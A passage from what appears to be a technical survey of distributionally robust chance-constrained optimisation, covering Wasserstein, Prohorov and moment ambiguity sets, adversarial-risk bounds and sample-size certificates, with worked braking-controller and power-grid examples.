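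Conformal prediction has the same property. It uses past cases to calibrate a threshold so that a new case from the same distribution fails with probability at most a chosen α. Clarke and Stellato (2026), in *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization*, use it to decide when an optimisation solver may stop early. On new problems from the calibration distribution, the answer is within 0.1 per cent of the optimum with probability at least 95 per cent. They prove that if the new problems come from a distribution within total variation distance r of the calibration distribution, the probability of success is still at least 1 − α − r. This follows from the inequality b ≤ a + r in the coin argument. A shift of 0.05 would therefore double the permitted failure rate from 5 to 10 per cent.

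That guarantee averages over the calibration data. Clarke and Stellato also give a guarantee that holds with high confidence for a particular calibration set, and it subtracts a further term for sampling error. With 100 calibration problems, as in most of their experiments, and 95 per cent confidence, this term is 13.6 percentage points, so a shift of one or two points adds little by comparison. But for a braking controller with an accepted risk of ε = 10^-5, a total variation radius of one percentage point would be a thousand times that risk.

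## Wasserstein and Prohorov sets: check a neighbourhood of every sample

Certifying a smaller risk under P does not protect against every distribution in a Wasserstein or Prohorov set, because these sets contain distributions that put probability where P puts none. Suppose a simulator draws road friction from P, the uniform distribution between 0.4 and 1.0, but the car's sensor rounds friction to two decimal places. Rounding moves a value by 0.0025 on average, so the rounded distribution is within Wasserstein distance 0.0025 of P. Friction is an exact multiple of 0.01 with probability zero under P and probability one after rounding. Finer rounding gives an example like this for any positive radius, so no risk level under P is low enough to guarantee safety across the whole set.

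Real controllers usually fail over a range of conditions, rather than only at exact multiples of 0.01. A small shift then matters only for scenarios near that range, so the remedy is to check every scenario within some distance R of each sampled one.

A pairing argument shows why this works. Draw a simulated scenario δ from P and a real one δ′ from Q, with any dependence between them. If a design x fails at δ′, then either the two scenarios lie more than R apart, or δ has a failure within distance R. Let V_P^R(x) be the probability under P that x fails somewhere within R of the scenario, which is the probability that the safety margin is at most R. Adding the probabilities of the two cases gives

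V_Q(x) ≤ V_P^R(x) + Pr{δ and δ′ lie more than R apart}.

Samples from P can bound the first term. The definition of the ambiguity set bounds the second, since it guarantees a pairing in which most pairs are close together.

### Prohorov sets

Erdoğan and Iyengar (2005), in *On two-stage convex chance constrained problems*, summarise a method for Prohorov sets that they developed in a companion article. Write the safety requirement as f(x, δ) ≤ 0, where f is convex in the design x, and let η be the Prohorov radius. The engineer draws N scenarios from P and solves the robust sampled problem

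minimise c·x subject to f(x, z) ≤ 0 for every z within η of any of the N samples.

When R = η, Strassen's pairing result for the Prohorov distance, which Dudley extended, bounds the second term of the inequality by η. The violation probability under Q is therefore at most V_P^η(x) + η, so the engineer has to certify V_P^η(x) ≤ ε − η.

An ordinary scenario bound can do that. The designs that are safe throughout a neighbourhood form a convex set, so the robust sampled problem is itself a scenario program with d variables. Using the bound that Calafiore and Campi had recently proved, Erdoğan and Iyengar require

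N ≥ (2d/(ε − η)) ln(2/(ε − η)) + (2/(ε − η)) ln(1/β) + 2d.

With ten variables, ε = 0.01, η = 0.005 and β = 10^-5, this comes to about 28,600 scenarios. Campi and Garatti's later theorem, applied at the level ε − η, reduces the number to about 5,900. Both guarantees hold for every Q in the set at once.

They also give a bound that covers every feasible design, which helps when a solver stops before reaching the optimum. Its sample size depends on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension v instead of the number of variables. The VC dimension is the largest number of scenarios for which the available designs can produce every possible pattern of passes and failures. The number of samples grows like (v/γ) log(1/γ), where γ = −2 log₂(η + 2^(−ε/2)), or roughly ε − 2.9η for small ε and η. This bound has three drawbacks: the VC dimension can be orders of magnitude larger than d, the radius must stay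 below about a third of ε, and the guarantee is the weaker of the two forms, for one Q fixed in advance.

Each sample now brings infinitely many constraints, one for each point of its neighbourhood. For a requirement that is linear in the scenario, f(x, δ) = a(x) + b(x)·δ, they reduce to one. The worst point in a Euclidean ball around sample δ_i lies in the direction of b(x), so the whole family is equivalent to

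f(x, δ_i) + η‖b(x)‖ ≤ 0,

where ‖b(x)‖ is the length of b(x). This is the ordinary constraint with some slack added.

Two-stage decisions are much harder. A network designer, for example, chooses the capacities first and routes the traffic after seeing the demand. A robust design then needs a workable routing for every demand in every neighbourhood. Checking this is NP-complete in general, so nobody expects a method that is fast in all cases. Erdoğan and Iyengar's algorithm avoids the difficulty by assuming that the user already has a list of the corners of a related polytope. They describe this assumption as serious and impossible to relax in general.

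According to *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*, methods of this family give problems that computers can solve quickly, but the set of designs they accept does not approach the set that meets the chance constraint, even with unlimited samples. One reason is that the program enforces the constraint throughout the neighbourhood of every sample, so drawing more scenarios than the bound requires only makes the design more cautious.

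The Prohorov radius η is also awkward because it is both a distance and a probability. If the engineer measures friction in per cent instead of fractions, all distances grow a hundredfold while the probabilities stay the same, so the set of radius η contains different distributions. Erdoğan and Iyengar say it is unclear how to choose η. They suggest a quarter of the breakdown point of the estimator used to obtain P. The breakdown point is the share of bad data that makes the estimator completely unreliable. For a median it is one half, giving η = 0.125, which exceeds any ε considered here.

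A Wasserstein set of radius μ lies inside the Prohorov set of radius √μ, so the method covers Wasserstein sets too. But η = 0.005 then requires μ to be at most 0.000025. This limit is looser when the distance and the probability can take different values.

### Adversarial risk and complexity

*Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) starts from a different problem, in which an opponent alters a model's inputs after training, for instance by putting a sticker on a traffic sign. It assigns each scenario δ a region of altered scenarios, and defines a design's adversarial risk as the probability under P that the design fails somewhere in the region around δ. When the region is a ball of radius R, this risk is V_P^R(x).

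Their designs come from a relaxed program, in which a sample may break the requirement at a price:

minimise c(x) + ρ Σ ξ_i subject to f(x, z) ≤ ξ_i for each chosen point z near sample i, with ξ_i ≥ 0.

The variable ξ_i measures how badly the design fails near sample i, and the designer sets its penalty weight ρ. Both c and f must be convex in x. The designer picks a finite number of points near each sample, perhaps only the sample itself, so the program stays as easy to solve as an ordinary one. The risk bound still covers the whole region, including the points left out of the program.

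The bound depends on a count, k, which Campi and colleagues call the adversarial complexity. A sample adds one to k if the final design fails anywhere in the region around it, or if one of the chosen points near it fails or lies exactly on the edge of failure, where f = 0. Counting samples with failures nearby measures how often the design is vulnerable on the data. k also includes samples with a point on the edge, to account for how closely the optimiser has fitted the design to those data. Counting failures alone would make the risk look too small.

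For k < N, the equation

C(N, k) t^(N−k) = (β/2N) Σ_{m=k}^{N−1} C(m, k) t^(m−k) + (β/6N) Σ_{m=N+1}^{4N} C(m, k) t^(m−k)

has two solutions, and one minus the smaller is the upper bound ε̄(k). With confidence 1 − β, the adversarial risk is at most ε̄(k). If all the chosen points lie inside the region, one minus the larger solution (or zero, if that is negative) is a lower bound at the same confidence. An explicit formula shows the size of the upper bound:

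ε̄(k) ≤ k/N + [2√(k+1)·(√ln(k+1) + 4 + √ln(1/β)) + ln(1/β)]/N.

The bound is the observed share k/N plus a correction that shrinks as N grows. It holds for any P, provided every design has zero probability of leaving a chosen point exactly on the edge. Continuous measurements normally satisfy this condition, but it is harder to ensure in classification, where the outcome is one of a few labels.

Complexity bounds of this kind need a consistent design rule, one that changes the design whenever a new sample contradicts it. Here a new sample may have a failure in its region while all its chosen points are safe, and the optimiser then leaves the design unchanged. Campi and colleagues therefore treat the output as a pair, made up of the design and a list of the samples with failures in their regions. Such a sample always changes the list, so the pair satisfies the consistency condition even where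 the design alone does not. They then prove that, with probability one, the number of samples whose removal would change the pair is exactly k.

In their first example, they fit a band to 500 noisy points along a curve and ask how often a disc around a new point, with a radius of up to 0.05, would stick out of the band. A band fitted to the points alone has complexity 24 and an adversarial risk of at most 11 per cent, with 99.99 per cent confidence. When the program also includes the four extreme points of each disc, the band becomes 13 per cent wider, the complexity falls to 7 and the bound falls to 5.5 per cent. Both cases use the same 500 points for the fit and the certificate.

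The engineer must still check whether the region around each sample contains a failure. For a band with straight edges and a ball-shaped region, two small convex programs find the nearest point on each edge, and the shorter of the two distances is the sample's safety margin. This margin is enough to determine whether the region contains a failure for any R. With curved edges, there may be no efficient way to find the nearest point, so Campi and colleagues suggest testing a fine grid of points, which makes the check approximate. A policy that can only be run in a simulator has the same problem, because no number of runs covers a whole neighbourhood unless the engineer knows how quickly the outcome can change with the scenario.

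### From adversarial risk to a Wasserstein guarantee

Although an opponent motivated the theory, Campi and colleagues use it to prove a bound for distribution shift with no opponent at all. Let k_R be the adversarial complexity for balls of radius R. If Q lies within Wasserstein distance μ of P, then with confidence at least 1 − β,

V_Q(x_N) ≤ ε̄(k_R) + μ/R.

The proof begins by pairing draws from P and Q. By the definition of the Wasserstein distance, for any small τ > 0 some pairing has an average distance of at most μ + τ between the two scenarios. By Markov's inequality, the paired scenarios are then more than R apart with probability at most (μ + τ)/R, since otherwise those pairs alone would push the average distance above μ + τ.

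Next comes the union bound from the start of the section, which adds this probability to V_P^R(x). Since τ can be as small as one likes, it drops out, leaving

V_Q(x) ≤ V_P^R(x) + μ/R.

The last step replaces the unobservable V_P^R(x_N) with its upper bound ε̄(k_R). Only this step can fail because of unlucky samples, and it fails with probability at most β.

Choosing R = √μ makes both the distance and the probability equal to √μ, which recovers the Prohorov method. Choosing R freely gives a better bound, and the units no longer matter, because a change of units multiplies μ and R by the same factor. If the engineer knows that no situation moves by more than R, the second term disappears and the adversarial risk alone bounds the risk in deployment.

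The inequality before the last step holds for any design, so it also covers a frozen policy. If N tests find no failure within R of any sample, the policy meets the risk level ε provided that

N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − (ε − μ/R)).

With β = 10^-6, ε = 0.01 and R = 200μ, each term is half of the permitted risk and the test needs 2,757 scenarios. The braking controller from the earlier example fails below friction 0.3, and simulated friction never falls below 0.4, so the controller passes for neighbourhoods up to R = 0.1. The certificate then covers every real distribution within μ = R/200 = 0.0005 of the simulated one.

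The main drawback of this approach is the safety margin it requires, which the sample count does not show. Because μ/R must stay below ε, the neighbourhood size R must be greater than μ/ε. To certify ε = 10^-5 with R = 0.1, the average shift in friction would have to be less than one millionth, however many tests are run.

### Choosing R, and distributions chosen after the samples

A larger R makes μ/R smaller, but brings more failures into the neighbourhoods and raises k_R. The best R is hard to predict, so Campi and colleagues let the user try h values and keep the one with the lowest bound. Each bound fails with probability at most β over the draw of the samples, so all h bounds hold together with confidence at least 1 − hβ. The user may therefore choose among them after seeing the data, as long as the h values were fixed beforehand.

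Making β thirty times smaller is enough to try thirty values of R, and it raises the number of scenarios in the frozen-policy test only from 1,375 to 1,714.

The guarantee also holds if someone chooses Q after seeing the samples and the finished design. The inequality V_Q(x) ≤ V_P^R(x) + μ/R holds for every design and every Q in the set, so P alone determines which draws are misleading, as with divergence sets.

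Yan, Parise and Bitar proved a Wasserstein scenario bound in 2022, and the first half of the proof above closely follows theirs. Their bound does not adjust to the complexity of the observed solution, so it doesn't get tighter when a data set turns out to be easy. It also applies only to designs that satisfy the requirement throughout a neighbourhood of every sample, and the size of that neighbourhood depends on the Wasserstein radius. Campi and colleagues remove both limits, so an engineer can take a design made without considering distribution shift and assess how much shift it tolerates.

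### How close the bound comes

Campi and colleagues examine how much the bound overstates the risk using an example where the true risk can be computed. They draw points uniformly from a disc of radius 1 and take their convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. The risk is the probability that a new point falls outside the hull. They then construct two distributions within the allowed Wasserstein distance. For the first, they move all the probability in a ring at the edge of the disc onto the edge itself. For the second, they move probability from just inside the hull to just outside it, so this distribution depends on the samples.

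| | 500 points, μ = 0.001 | 2,000 points, μ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Values of R tried | 30 | 50 |
| Best R | 0.023 | 0.0061 |
| μ/R | 0.043 | 0.016 |
| Bound on the risk | 0.2088 | 0.0662 |
| Risk when the outer ring moves to the edge | 0.0719 | 0.0259 |
| Risk when points near the hull's border move out | 0.1178 | 0.0374 |
| Confidence | 99.9% | 99.99% |

In both cases the bound is about 1.8 times the larger constructed risk. The true worst case could be higher than that risk, since neither construction is provably the worst. The ring raises the risk less because it uses part of its allowance on points that already lay outside the hull. The bound also has to hold for any P and for nearly every draw, while the experiment used one P and one draw for each column. On this evidence the bound is reasonably tight, but few safety engineers would accept a guaranteed risk of 21 per cent.

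Campi and colleagues test the method on real data from 16 nominally identical flights of a remotely piloted, 5.5 per cent scale model aircraft at NASA's Langley Research Center. In each flight, the pilot raised the nose until the aircraft stalled and then recovered. The task is to predict the lift coefficient from the angles of attack and sideslip, again with a band that should contain the true value. Separate studies had shown that the same data point typically varies between flights within a certain ellipsoid, so Campi and colleagues use that ellipsoid as the adversarial region. They fit one band that ignores the ellipsoids and another that uses 15 points on the surface of each. Both are fitted to 1,350 data points from 12 of the flights, and the other four flights are kept for testing.

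| | Ordinary band | Robust band |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 0.127 | 0.150 |
| Misses on other points from the 12 flights | 1.36% | 0.20% |
| Adversarial complexity | 108 | 14 |
| Bounds on the adversarial risk | 4.8% to 12.0% | 0.20% to 2.93% |
| Misses on the 4 unseen flights | 1.92% | 0.34% |
| The same, multiplied by four | 7.6% | 1.36% |

Making the band 18 per cent wider reduces the upper bound on adversarial risk by a factor of four. The unseen flights are a weaker test than they appear, because the adversarial risk counts a miss if any point of the ellipsoid leaves the band, and each recorded point is only one point of some ellipsoid. Campi and colleagues wanted to group the test points in fours and count a miss whenever one of the four left the band. They could not tell which points belonged together, so they multiplied the observed rate by four. This overcounts when several points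 of a group miss, and undercounts because four points cannot represent a whole ellipsoid. They hoped the two errors would roughly cancel.

The outcome for the ordinary band depends on that factor. The observed 1.92 per cent lies below the lower bound, but any factor between 2.5 and 6.25 would have put it inside the interval. The robust band passes with or without the factor. The 5,000 test points come from only four flights, so they provide far fewer than 5,000 independent tests of how flights differ. The comparison checks the adversarial risk but not the term μ/R, because nobody estimated a Wasserstein distance between the two groups of flights.

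### Reachable sets

*Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (Pantazis and Chong, 2026) applies the theorem with whole trajectories as scenarios. A reachable set contains the states a system may be in at a given time, and engineers use it to check that the system avoids danger. The program fits a ball, an ellipsoid or a zonotope (a symmetric polytope) for each time step, and a trajectory counts as a violation if it is outside the set at any step. A higher penalty for leaving sampled trajectories outside gives larger sets and lower risk.

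With the shape fixed, the violation probability for every Q within distance μ of P is again at most ε̄(k) + μ/R. The choice of distance between trajectories now has a large effect. If a trajectory shifts by 0.01 in one coordinate at each of 26 time steps, the largest shift at any step is 0.01, but the Euclidean distance over the whole trajectory is 0.051. The theorem allows either distance, as long as μ and R use the same one.

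Pantazis and Chong simulate a system with two state variables over 25 steps. In their first experiment, they allow every coordinate of every sampled state to move by up to 0.03, and the share of test trajectories that leave the sets under such changes stays below the bound on the adversarial risk. To test a distribution shift, they move the mean of the initial state by 0.01 in each coordinate, widen its spread by 5 per cent, and change the disturbances slightly. They calculate that μ = 0.0243 is large enough to cover the shift. In five experiments with 1,000 training trajectories each, the observed risk on 3,000 shifted trajectories stays below the bound for all three shapes.

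How much this means depends on R, which they do not state for the shift test. If R was 0.03, as in the first experiment, μ/R alone is 0.81, so the bound would still hold if four out of five trajectories left their sets. Reducing μ/R to 0.05 would require an R of 0.486. The initial states in the first experiment lay within 0.6 of zero in one coordinate and 0.45 in the other, so sets that allow for a neighbourhood that large would be very large themselves. Pantazis and Chong warn that μ/R can grow considerably for larger shifts unless the user adjusts R. Their test is consistent with the theorem, but it doesn't establish that the bound is useful for a shift of this size.

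### The exact worst case

Markov's inequality counts every pair that is far apart as exactly R apart, ignoring any extra distance, so its bound is looser than necessary. For a fixed design and a known P, the exact worst case has a simple form, which *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* takes from work by Blanchet and Murthy and by Gao and Kleywegt. The radius μ limits how much probability can move and how far. To construct the worst distribution, move scenarios to their nearest points of failure, starting with the smallest safety margin, until the limit is reached. The last scenario may have only part of its probability moved, and scenarios with larger margins stay where they are.

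To keep the risk at or below ε, moving the nearest fraction ε of the probability into failure must use up at least the whole budget. For N equally likely scenarios, with margins sorted from smallest to largest, the condition is

(1/N) · (sum of the εN smallest margins) ≥ μ.

Equivalently, after dividing by ε, the fraction ε of the probability nearest to failure must lie, on average, at least μ/ε from failure. The rule needs μ > 0, because at μ = 0 the inequality holds even for scenarios that already fail.

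Suppose there are 1,000 scenarios, ε = 0.01, and the ten smallest margins are 0.02, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12, 0.14, 0.16 and 0.18. Their average is 0.10, so the design tolerates μ up to 0.001. Two of the ten scenarios are within 0.05 of failure, but the larger margins of the other eight make up for them. If we treat these 1,000 scenarios as the whole of P, the neighbourhood bound is smallest when R is just under 0.14. Seven scenarios have smaller margins than that, so the bound is 0.007 + 0.001/0.14, or 1.41 per cent, compared with the exact answer of 1 per cent.

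With the best R, the bound using μ/R is at most twice the exact worst-case risk, before any allowance for sampling error. To see this, let b be the exact worst-case risk, so that the budget μ is just enough to move the nearest fraction b of the probability, and set R just below the largest margin in that fraction. The probability of a margin below R is then at most b. The budget is at most b times the largest margin, so μ/R is also at most b, up to an arbitrarily small difference. The bound is the sum of these two terms.

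In the braking example, the exact rule also gives the Wasserstein radius needed to put a given share of journeys on ice. Friction is uniform between 0.4 and 1.0 under P, and the controller fails below 0.3, so the 5 per cent of journeys nearest to failure have margins between 0.1 and 0.13, with an average of 0.115. Moving them onto ice takes a shift of 0.05 × 0.115 = 0.00575. A Wasserstein set with a slightly larger radius therefore contains a distribution in which 5 per cent of journeys meet ice. No density-ratio or Kullback-Leibler set around P contains such a distribution. For a risk of 1 per cent, the average margin is 0.103 and the largest tolerable shift is 0.00103. The frozen-policy test above reached about half of that, mainly because of sampling error.

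*Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* centres the set on the data points, so μ has to cover sampling error as well as any real shift. With that centre, an optimiser can use the exact rule to find a design. For a single linear requirement, a scenario's margin is the slack in the constraint divided by the size of its coefficients, measured in a norm that matches the distance. The margin is zero if the scenario already fails. Setting it to zero in those cases requires one yes-or-no variable per scenario, which makes the problem a mixed-integer program that standard software can solve. Compared with an ordinary chance constraint on N data points, the Wasserstein set adds only N + 1 continuous variables and N constraints. Popular convex approximations avoid the yes-or-no variables, but they can produce designs that are far more expensive than necessary.

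## Moment sets: guarantee safety from means and variances alone

A moment set for several uncertain quantities can fix their mean m and their covariance matrix Σ, which lists each quantity's variance and how strongly each pair varies together. Researchers call this a Chebyshev ambiguity set because, as Kuhn and colleagues explain, Chebyshev's inequality is the solution of a worst-case problem over such a set.

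A moment set suits engineers who can estimate means and variances but cannot justify a particular shape of distribution. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Flow with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraints* (Roald, Oldewurtel and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of European electricity trading. Trades made during the day, which the grid operator does not control, change the output of power stations. These changes could follow almost any distribution, even a discrete one, but past data still give a mean and a covariance. *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* (2021) cites a similar argument from finance, that the mean and covariance are all one can reasonably extract from a history of asset returns.

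### The Cantelli condition

Suppose a design x meets its requirement when Y = a(x) + b(x)·δ is at most 0. Y has mean a(x) + b(x)·m and standard deviation s = √(b(x)ᵀΣb(x)). Let λ be the number of standard deviations by which the mean lies below 0, and let Z be Y minus its mean, divided by s. The design fails when Z > λ.

For any u > 0, a failure implies (Z + u)² > (λ + u)². The average of (Z + u)² is 1 + u², so by Markov's inequality a failure has probability at most (1 + u²)/(λ + u)². This is smallest at u = 1/λ, which gives

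V_Q(x) ≤ 1/(1 + λ²).

This is Cantelli's inequality, the one-sided version of Chebyshev's. The risk is at most ε for every distribution in the set if

λ ≥ √((1 − ε)/ε).

At ε = 0.01, the mean must lie 9.95 standard deviations from the limit, compared with 2.33 if Y is known to be normal. At ε = 10^-5, it must lie 316 standard deviations away, compared with 4.26 for a normal Y.

An optimiser can include the condition directly, as

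a(x) + b(x)·m + √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(b(x)ᵀΣb(x)) ≤ 0.

This is a second-order cone constraint, which standard solvers handle well. Guo, Xu and Zhang, in *Convergence Analysis for Mathematical Programs with Distributionally Robust Chance Constraint*, credit the result to Calafiore and El Ghaoui. Hanasusanto, Roitch and colleagues (2015), in *A distributionally robust perspective on uncertainty quantification and chance constrained programming*, show that the condition is the same when Σ is only an upper bound on the covariance. In the power-grid problem of Roald and colleagues, the standard deviation doesn't depend on the design, so the engineer can compute the margin beforehand and the constraint stays linear.

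### The worst distribution

The margin cannot be smaller, because a two-valued distribution reaches the bound. It puts probability ε just past the limit and the rest on a single value 1/λ standard deviations below the mean. At ε = 0.01, 1% of cases lie 9.95 standard deviations above the mean and the other 99% lie 0.1 standard deviations below it.

This exact distribution is implausible. A few measurements with different values would rule it out, and it changes with the design, because its rare value always lies just past the limit the engineer has chosen. A roughly similar distribution is more plausible, for example in a machine that runs almost steadily apart from a rare, violent fault.

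It is extreme because the rare value accounts for 99 per cent of the variance. If the engineer knows that the spread among the ordinary 99 cases accounts for 90 per cent of the variance, the remaining case can lie, on average, only about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean. Knowing how much of the variance comes from ordinary operation therefore helps a great deal.

### Why passing samples prove nothing

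In the braking example, friction has mean 0.7 and standard deviation 0.173 under P, and the controller fails below 0.3. That limit is 2.31 standard deviations below the mean, so Cantelli's inequality bounds the risk at 15.8 per cent. The worst distribution puts friction just under 0.3 on 15.8 per cent of journeys and at 0.775 on the rest.

The violation probability under P is already zero and cannot be lower, so no adjusted risk level can bring the risk below 15.8 per cent under every Q.

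Limiting the set to the simulator's range of 0.4 to 1.0 excludes the ice but doesn't restore an adjusted level. A distribution with half its probability on 0.527 and half on 0.873 has the same mean and variance as P. Those two values have probability zero under P, so a policy that failed only there would pass every simulated test but fail on every journey under the two-point distribution.

The Cantelli condition works because the engineer can use the formula for Y to locate the failures. There is no such formula for a policy known only through simulator runs, but an engineer can still get a guarantee by proving that the policy is safe everywhere within λ standard deviations of the mean, in every direction. For n uncertain quantities, the squared distance (δ − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(δ − m) has average n, so it exceeds λ² with probability at most n/λ². With 50 quantities and ε = 0.01, the safe region would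 have to extend about 71 standard deviations from the mean.

### Estimating the moments

Samples are now used only to estimate m and Σ. The number needed depends on how accurate the estimates must be, not directly on ε. But a set built on fixed moments treats the estimates as exact, which *Mean-Covariance Robust Risk Measurement* calls worrying.

The error can be large for the very distributions that the set is meant to cover. In 100 observations from the two-value distribution with ε = 0.01, the rare value has a 37 per cent chance of never appearing. If it doesn't appear, the estimated variance is zero.

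Delage and Ye (2010), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization Under Moment Uncertainty with Application to Data-Driven Problems*, replace the fixed moments with a confidence region computed from the data. If m₀ and Σ₀ are the sample mean and covariance, their set contains every distribution whose mean and spread satisfy

(E[δ] − m₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (E[δ] − m₀) ≤ γ₁ and E[(δ − m₀)(δ − m₀)ᵀ] ≼ γ₂Σ₀.

The first condition keeps the true mean within √γ₁ estimated standard deviations of the sample mean in every direction. The second limits the average squared deviation from the sample mean in every direction to γ₂ times its estimate. The confidence parameter β now covers the chance of drawing a sample whose confidence region misses the true moments. The region requires scenarios to stay within a known bounded range, which limits how much a rare value missing from the sample could add to the variance.

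Repeating the Cantelli argument for the worst mean and variance in this set gives a margin, in estimated standard deviations, of √(γ₂/ε) if γ₁ ≥ εγ₂, and otherwise

√γ₁ + √((1 − ε)/ε) · √(γ₂ − γ₁).

With ε = 0.01 and γ₂ = 1.2, the margin is at most 10.95 for any γ₁. Allowing for a variance 20 per cent above its estimate therefore adds about 10 per cent to the margin, and also allowing for an error in the mean adds almost nothing.

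Lei and Mehrotra (2024), in *Convergence and Bound Computation for Chance Constrained Distributionally Robust Models*, prefer to limit the variance around the true mean because this measures dispersion. *Distributionally Robust Complex Chance-Constrained Optimization* (2026) also uses a covariance limit and a mean known only to lie in an ellipsoid, for problems with complex-valued data. In such sets, the possible error in the mean adds directly to the margin, so an error of up to 0.1 standard deviations raises the margin from 9.95 to 10.05 standard deviations.

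All of this assumes that the samples come from the deployment distribution. Samples from a simulator estimate the simulator's moments, so γ₁ and γ₂ must also cover the difference between P and Q. If 5 per cent of real journeys have friction 0.2 and the rest follow the simulator, γ₂ must be at least 1.37, even with unlimited simulated data.

An engineer worried about outliers might use the mean absolute deviation instead of the variance. Hanasusanto and colleagues note that such measures may be easier to estimate reliably. For symmetric distributions, they find the margin must be 1/(2ε) mean absolute deviations, or 50 at ε = 0.01. For normal data, this is 40 standard deviations, a much larger margin than the variance gives.

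### Assuming a shape

Hanasusanto and colleagues recommend the smallest set that contains the true distribution with high confidence and still permits efficient computation. One way to shrink a moment set is to assume that Y is symmetric about its mean or unimodal (its density has a single peak).

If Y is assumed only to be symmetric, the probability of each tail is at most half of Chebyshev's two-sided bound. The other formulas in the table come from Roald and colleagues, who use Gauss's bound when Y is both symmetric and unimodal. The unimodal formulas hold for ε up to one sixth.

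| Known about Y besides its mean and variance | Margin in standard deviations | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 10^-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | √((1 − ε)/ε) | 3.00 | 9.95 | 316 |
| Symmetric | √(1/(2ε)) | 2.24 | 7.07 | 224 |
| Unimodal | √(4/(9ε) − 1) | 1.86 | 6.59 | 211 |
| Symmetric and unimodal | √(2/(9ε)) | 1.49 | 4.71 | 149 |
| Normal | from the normal distribution | 1.28 | 2.33 | 4.26 |

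At small ε, assuming unimodality reduces the margin by a third, and assuming symmetry as well reduces it by slightly more than half in total. The margin still grows like 1/√ε, because even a symmetric distribution with a single peak can have a long, flat tail. At ε = 0.01, the worst such distribution has 94 per cent of its probability exactly at the mean and the rest spread evenly over 7.07 standard deviations on either side.

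Roald and colleagues tested these margins on a standard model of a 118-bus power grid, using forecast errors recorded by the Austrian grid operator. They allowed each line and generator to exceed its limit with probability 0.1, then counted violations in 2,207 recorded cases. Among the constraints with no slack beyond the required margin, the average violation rate was 0.25 per cent with the Cantelli margin, 3 per cent with the unimodal margin and 7 per cent with the symmetric unimodal margin. The normal margin came closest to the permitted 10 per cent. Its average rate was below that level, but the rates for a few constraints were slightly above it.

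The normal margin did well even though a statistical test rejected normality for most constraints. Each line flow is a weighted sum of many forecast errors, which tends towards a normal distribution near its centre. A good fit near the centre is less reassuring for a risk of 10^-5, which depends on the far tail. Roald and colleagues also computed the moments from the same cases they used to count violations, so the comparison tests the assumed shape of the distribution but not the error in estimating its moments.

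A second test found the data consistent with unimodality for most constraints but did not establish it. A single peak in the joint distribution of the inputs also does not guarantee a single peak in the distribution of Y. For n inputs, it guarantees only a looser property, α-unimodality with α = n, where α = 1 is ordinary unimodality on a line. *The Value of Including Unimodality Information in Distributionally Robust Optimal Power Flow* (2018) notes that the α-unimodality requirement disappears as α grows.

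If Y is also symmetric, the margin is (2/(α + 2))^(1/α) · √(1/(2ε)). At ε = 0.01 and α = 50 this is 6.63, only 6 per cent below the margin for symmetry alone. Design methods that use α-unimodality also need to know where the peak is. *Distributionally Robust Chance Constrained Optimal Power Flow Assuming Unimodal Distributions* (2018) allows the peak's location to be uncertain, but requires the design to be safe for every candidate location.

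### Several requirements at once

A system usually has many limits, and the engineer wants the probability of breaking any of them to stay below ε. The simplest method divides ε among the limits. With 100 limits and ε = 0.01, each is allowed a risk of 0.0001 and needs a margin of 100 standard deviations, ten times the margin for a single limit. Under a normal distribution, the margin would rise only from 2.33 to 3.72 standard deviations.

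Hanasusanto and colleagues show that solving a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem that solvers handle efficiently, gives the exact worst-case probability that a fixed design breaks at least one of its linear requirements. This avoids dividing ε among the requirements. But checking a fixed design becomes NP-hard in general if the engineer also assumes that the uncertain quantities are independent. A single convex quadratic requirement can also make the check NP-hard, even when the set specifies only the range of the scenarios.

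Optimising the design is harder than checking it. Küçükyavuz and Jiang report that joint requirements make the problem NP-hard if the set uses covariances or confines the scenarios to a box, or if the design changes the coefficients of the uncertain quantities. Hanasusanto and colleagues found an efficient exact method for sets defined by the mean and the mean absolute deviation, provided the design affects only the limits and not the coefficients. Inventory planning often has this form. Adding symmetry makes the problem NP-hard again.

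The proposed heuristic for the hard cases starts from a safe design and alternates between two convex problems. The first computes the worst-case probability for the current design. The second searches for a design with a lower objective value while holding some of the variables from the first fixed. Every design along the way meets the joint requirement, so the engineer can stop at any time, but the final design may not be optimal.

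### Sample-based approximations

Lei and Mehrotra approximate ambiguity sets in general, including moment sets. They scatter points over the range of possible scenarios, keep only the distributions in the set that put all their probability on those points, and solve the resulting finite problem. The points serve as a grid, so they need not follow P.

Lei and Mehrotra prove that the optimal cost of the finite problem approaches the true optimal cost as the points fill the range. With uniformly scattered points, the error bound shrinks roughly like (log N/N)^(1/(2n)) for N points and n uncertain quantities. For ten quantities, halving the bound takes about a million times as many points. They describe this as a worst-case rate and report that, in their experience, 500 to 1,000 points were enough for ten quantities. They also solve the finite problem on about ten independent batches of points,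 which gives a confidence interval for its expected optimal cost.

This guarantee applies to the cost and does not limit V_Q for every Q in the set. In the model, the safety requirement has to hold only under the distribution that is worst for the cost, which may not be the one most likely to cause a failure. The finite problem is also optimistic because it leaves out every distribution with probability between the grid points. The proof assumes a bounded range and a limit on the densities of the continuous distributions, which excludes smooth distributions arbitrarily close to Cantelli's two-value worst case.

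Guo and colleagues study the worst-case violation probability over the whole set. They show that replacing the true set with an approximate one changes this probability by at most the distance between the two sets. They measure that distance by how much the probability of any design's safe region can differ, so an engineer still has to bound it before the result gives a certificate.

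## One safety check under every kind of set: samples and margins compared

Suppose a fixed policy fails whenever a random disturbance exceeds a limit c. Under P the disturbance is standard normal, so c is measured in standard deviations. The accepted risk is ε = 0.01 and the confidence parameter is β = 10^-6.

The table gives two numbers. The first is how many tests without a failure would certify the policy if an engineer can only run it in a simulator. The second is the smallest c that keeps the risk within ε for every distribution in the set, which an engineer can calculate if they know P and how the policy fails.

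A policy at the smallest c would pass the tests only about once in a million attempts, so the last column gives the c at which a policy passes nine times in ten.

| Ambiguity set | Tests without a failure | Smallest c | c for a 90% chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,375 | 2.33 | 3.79 |
| Density ratio, M = 2 | 2,757 | 2.58 | 3.96 |
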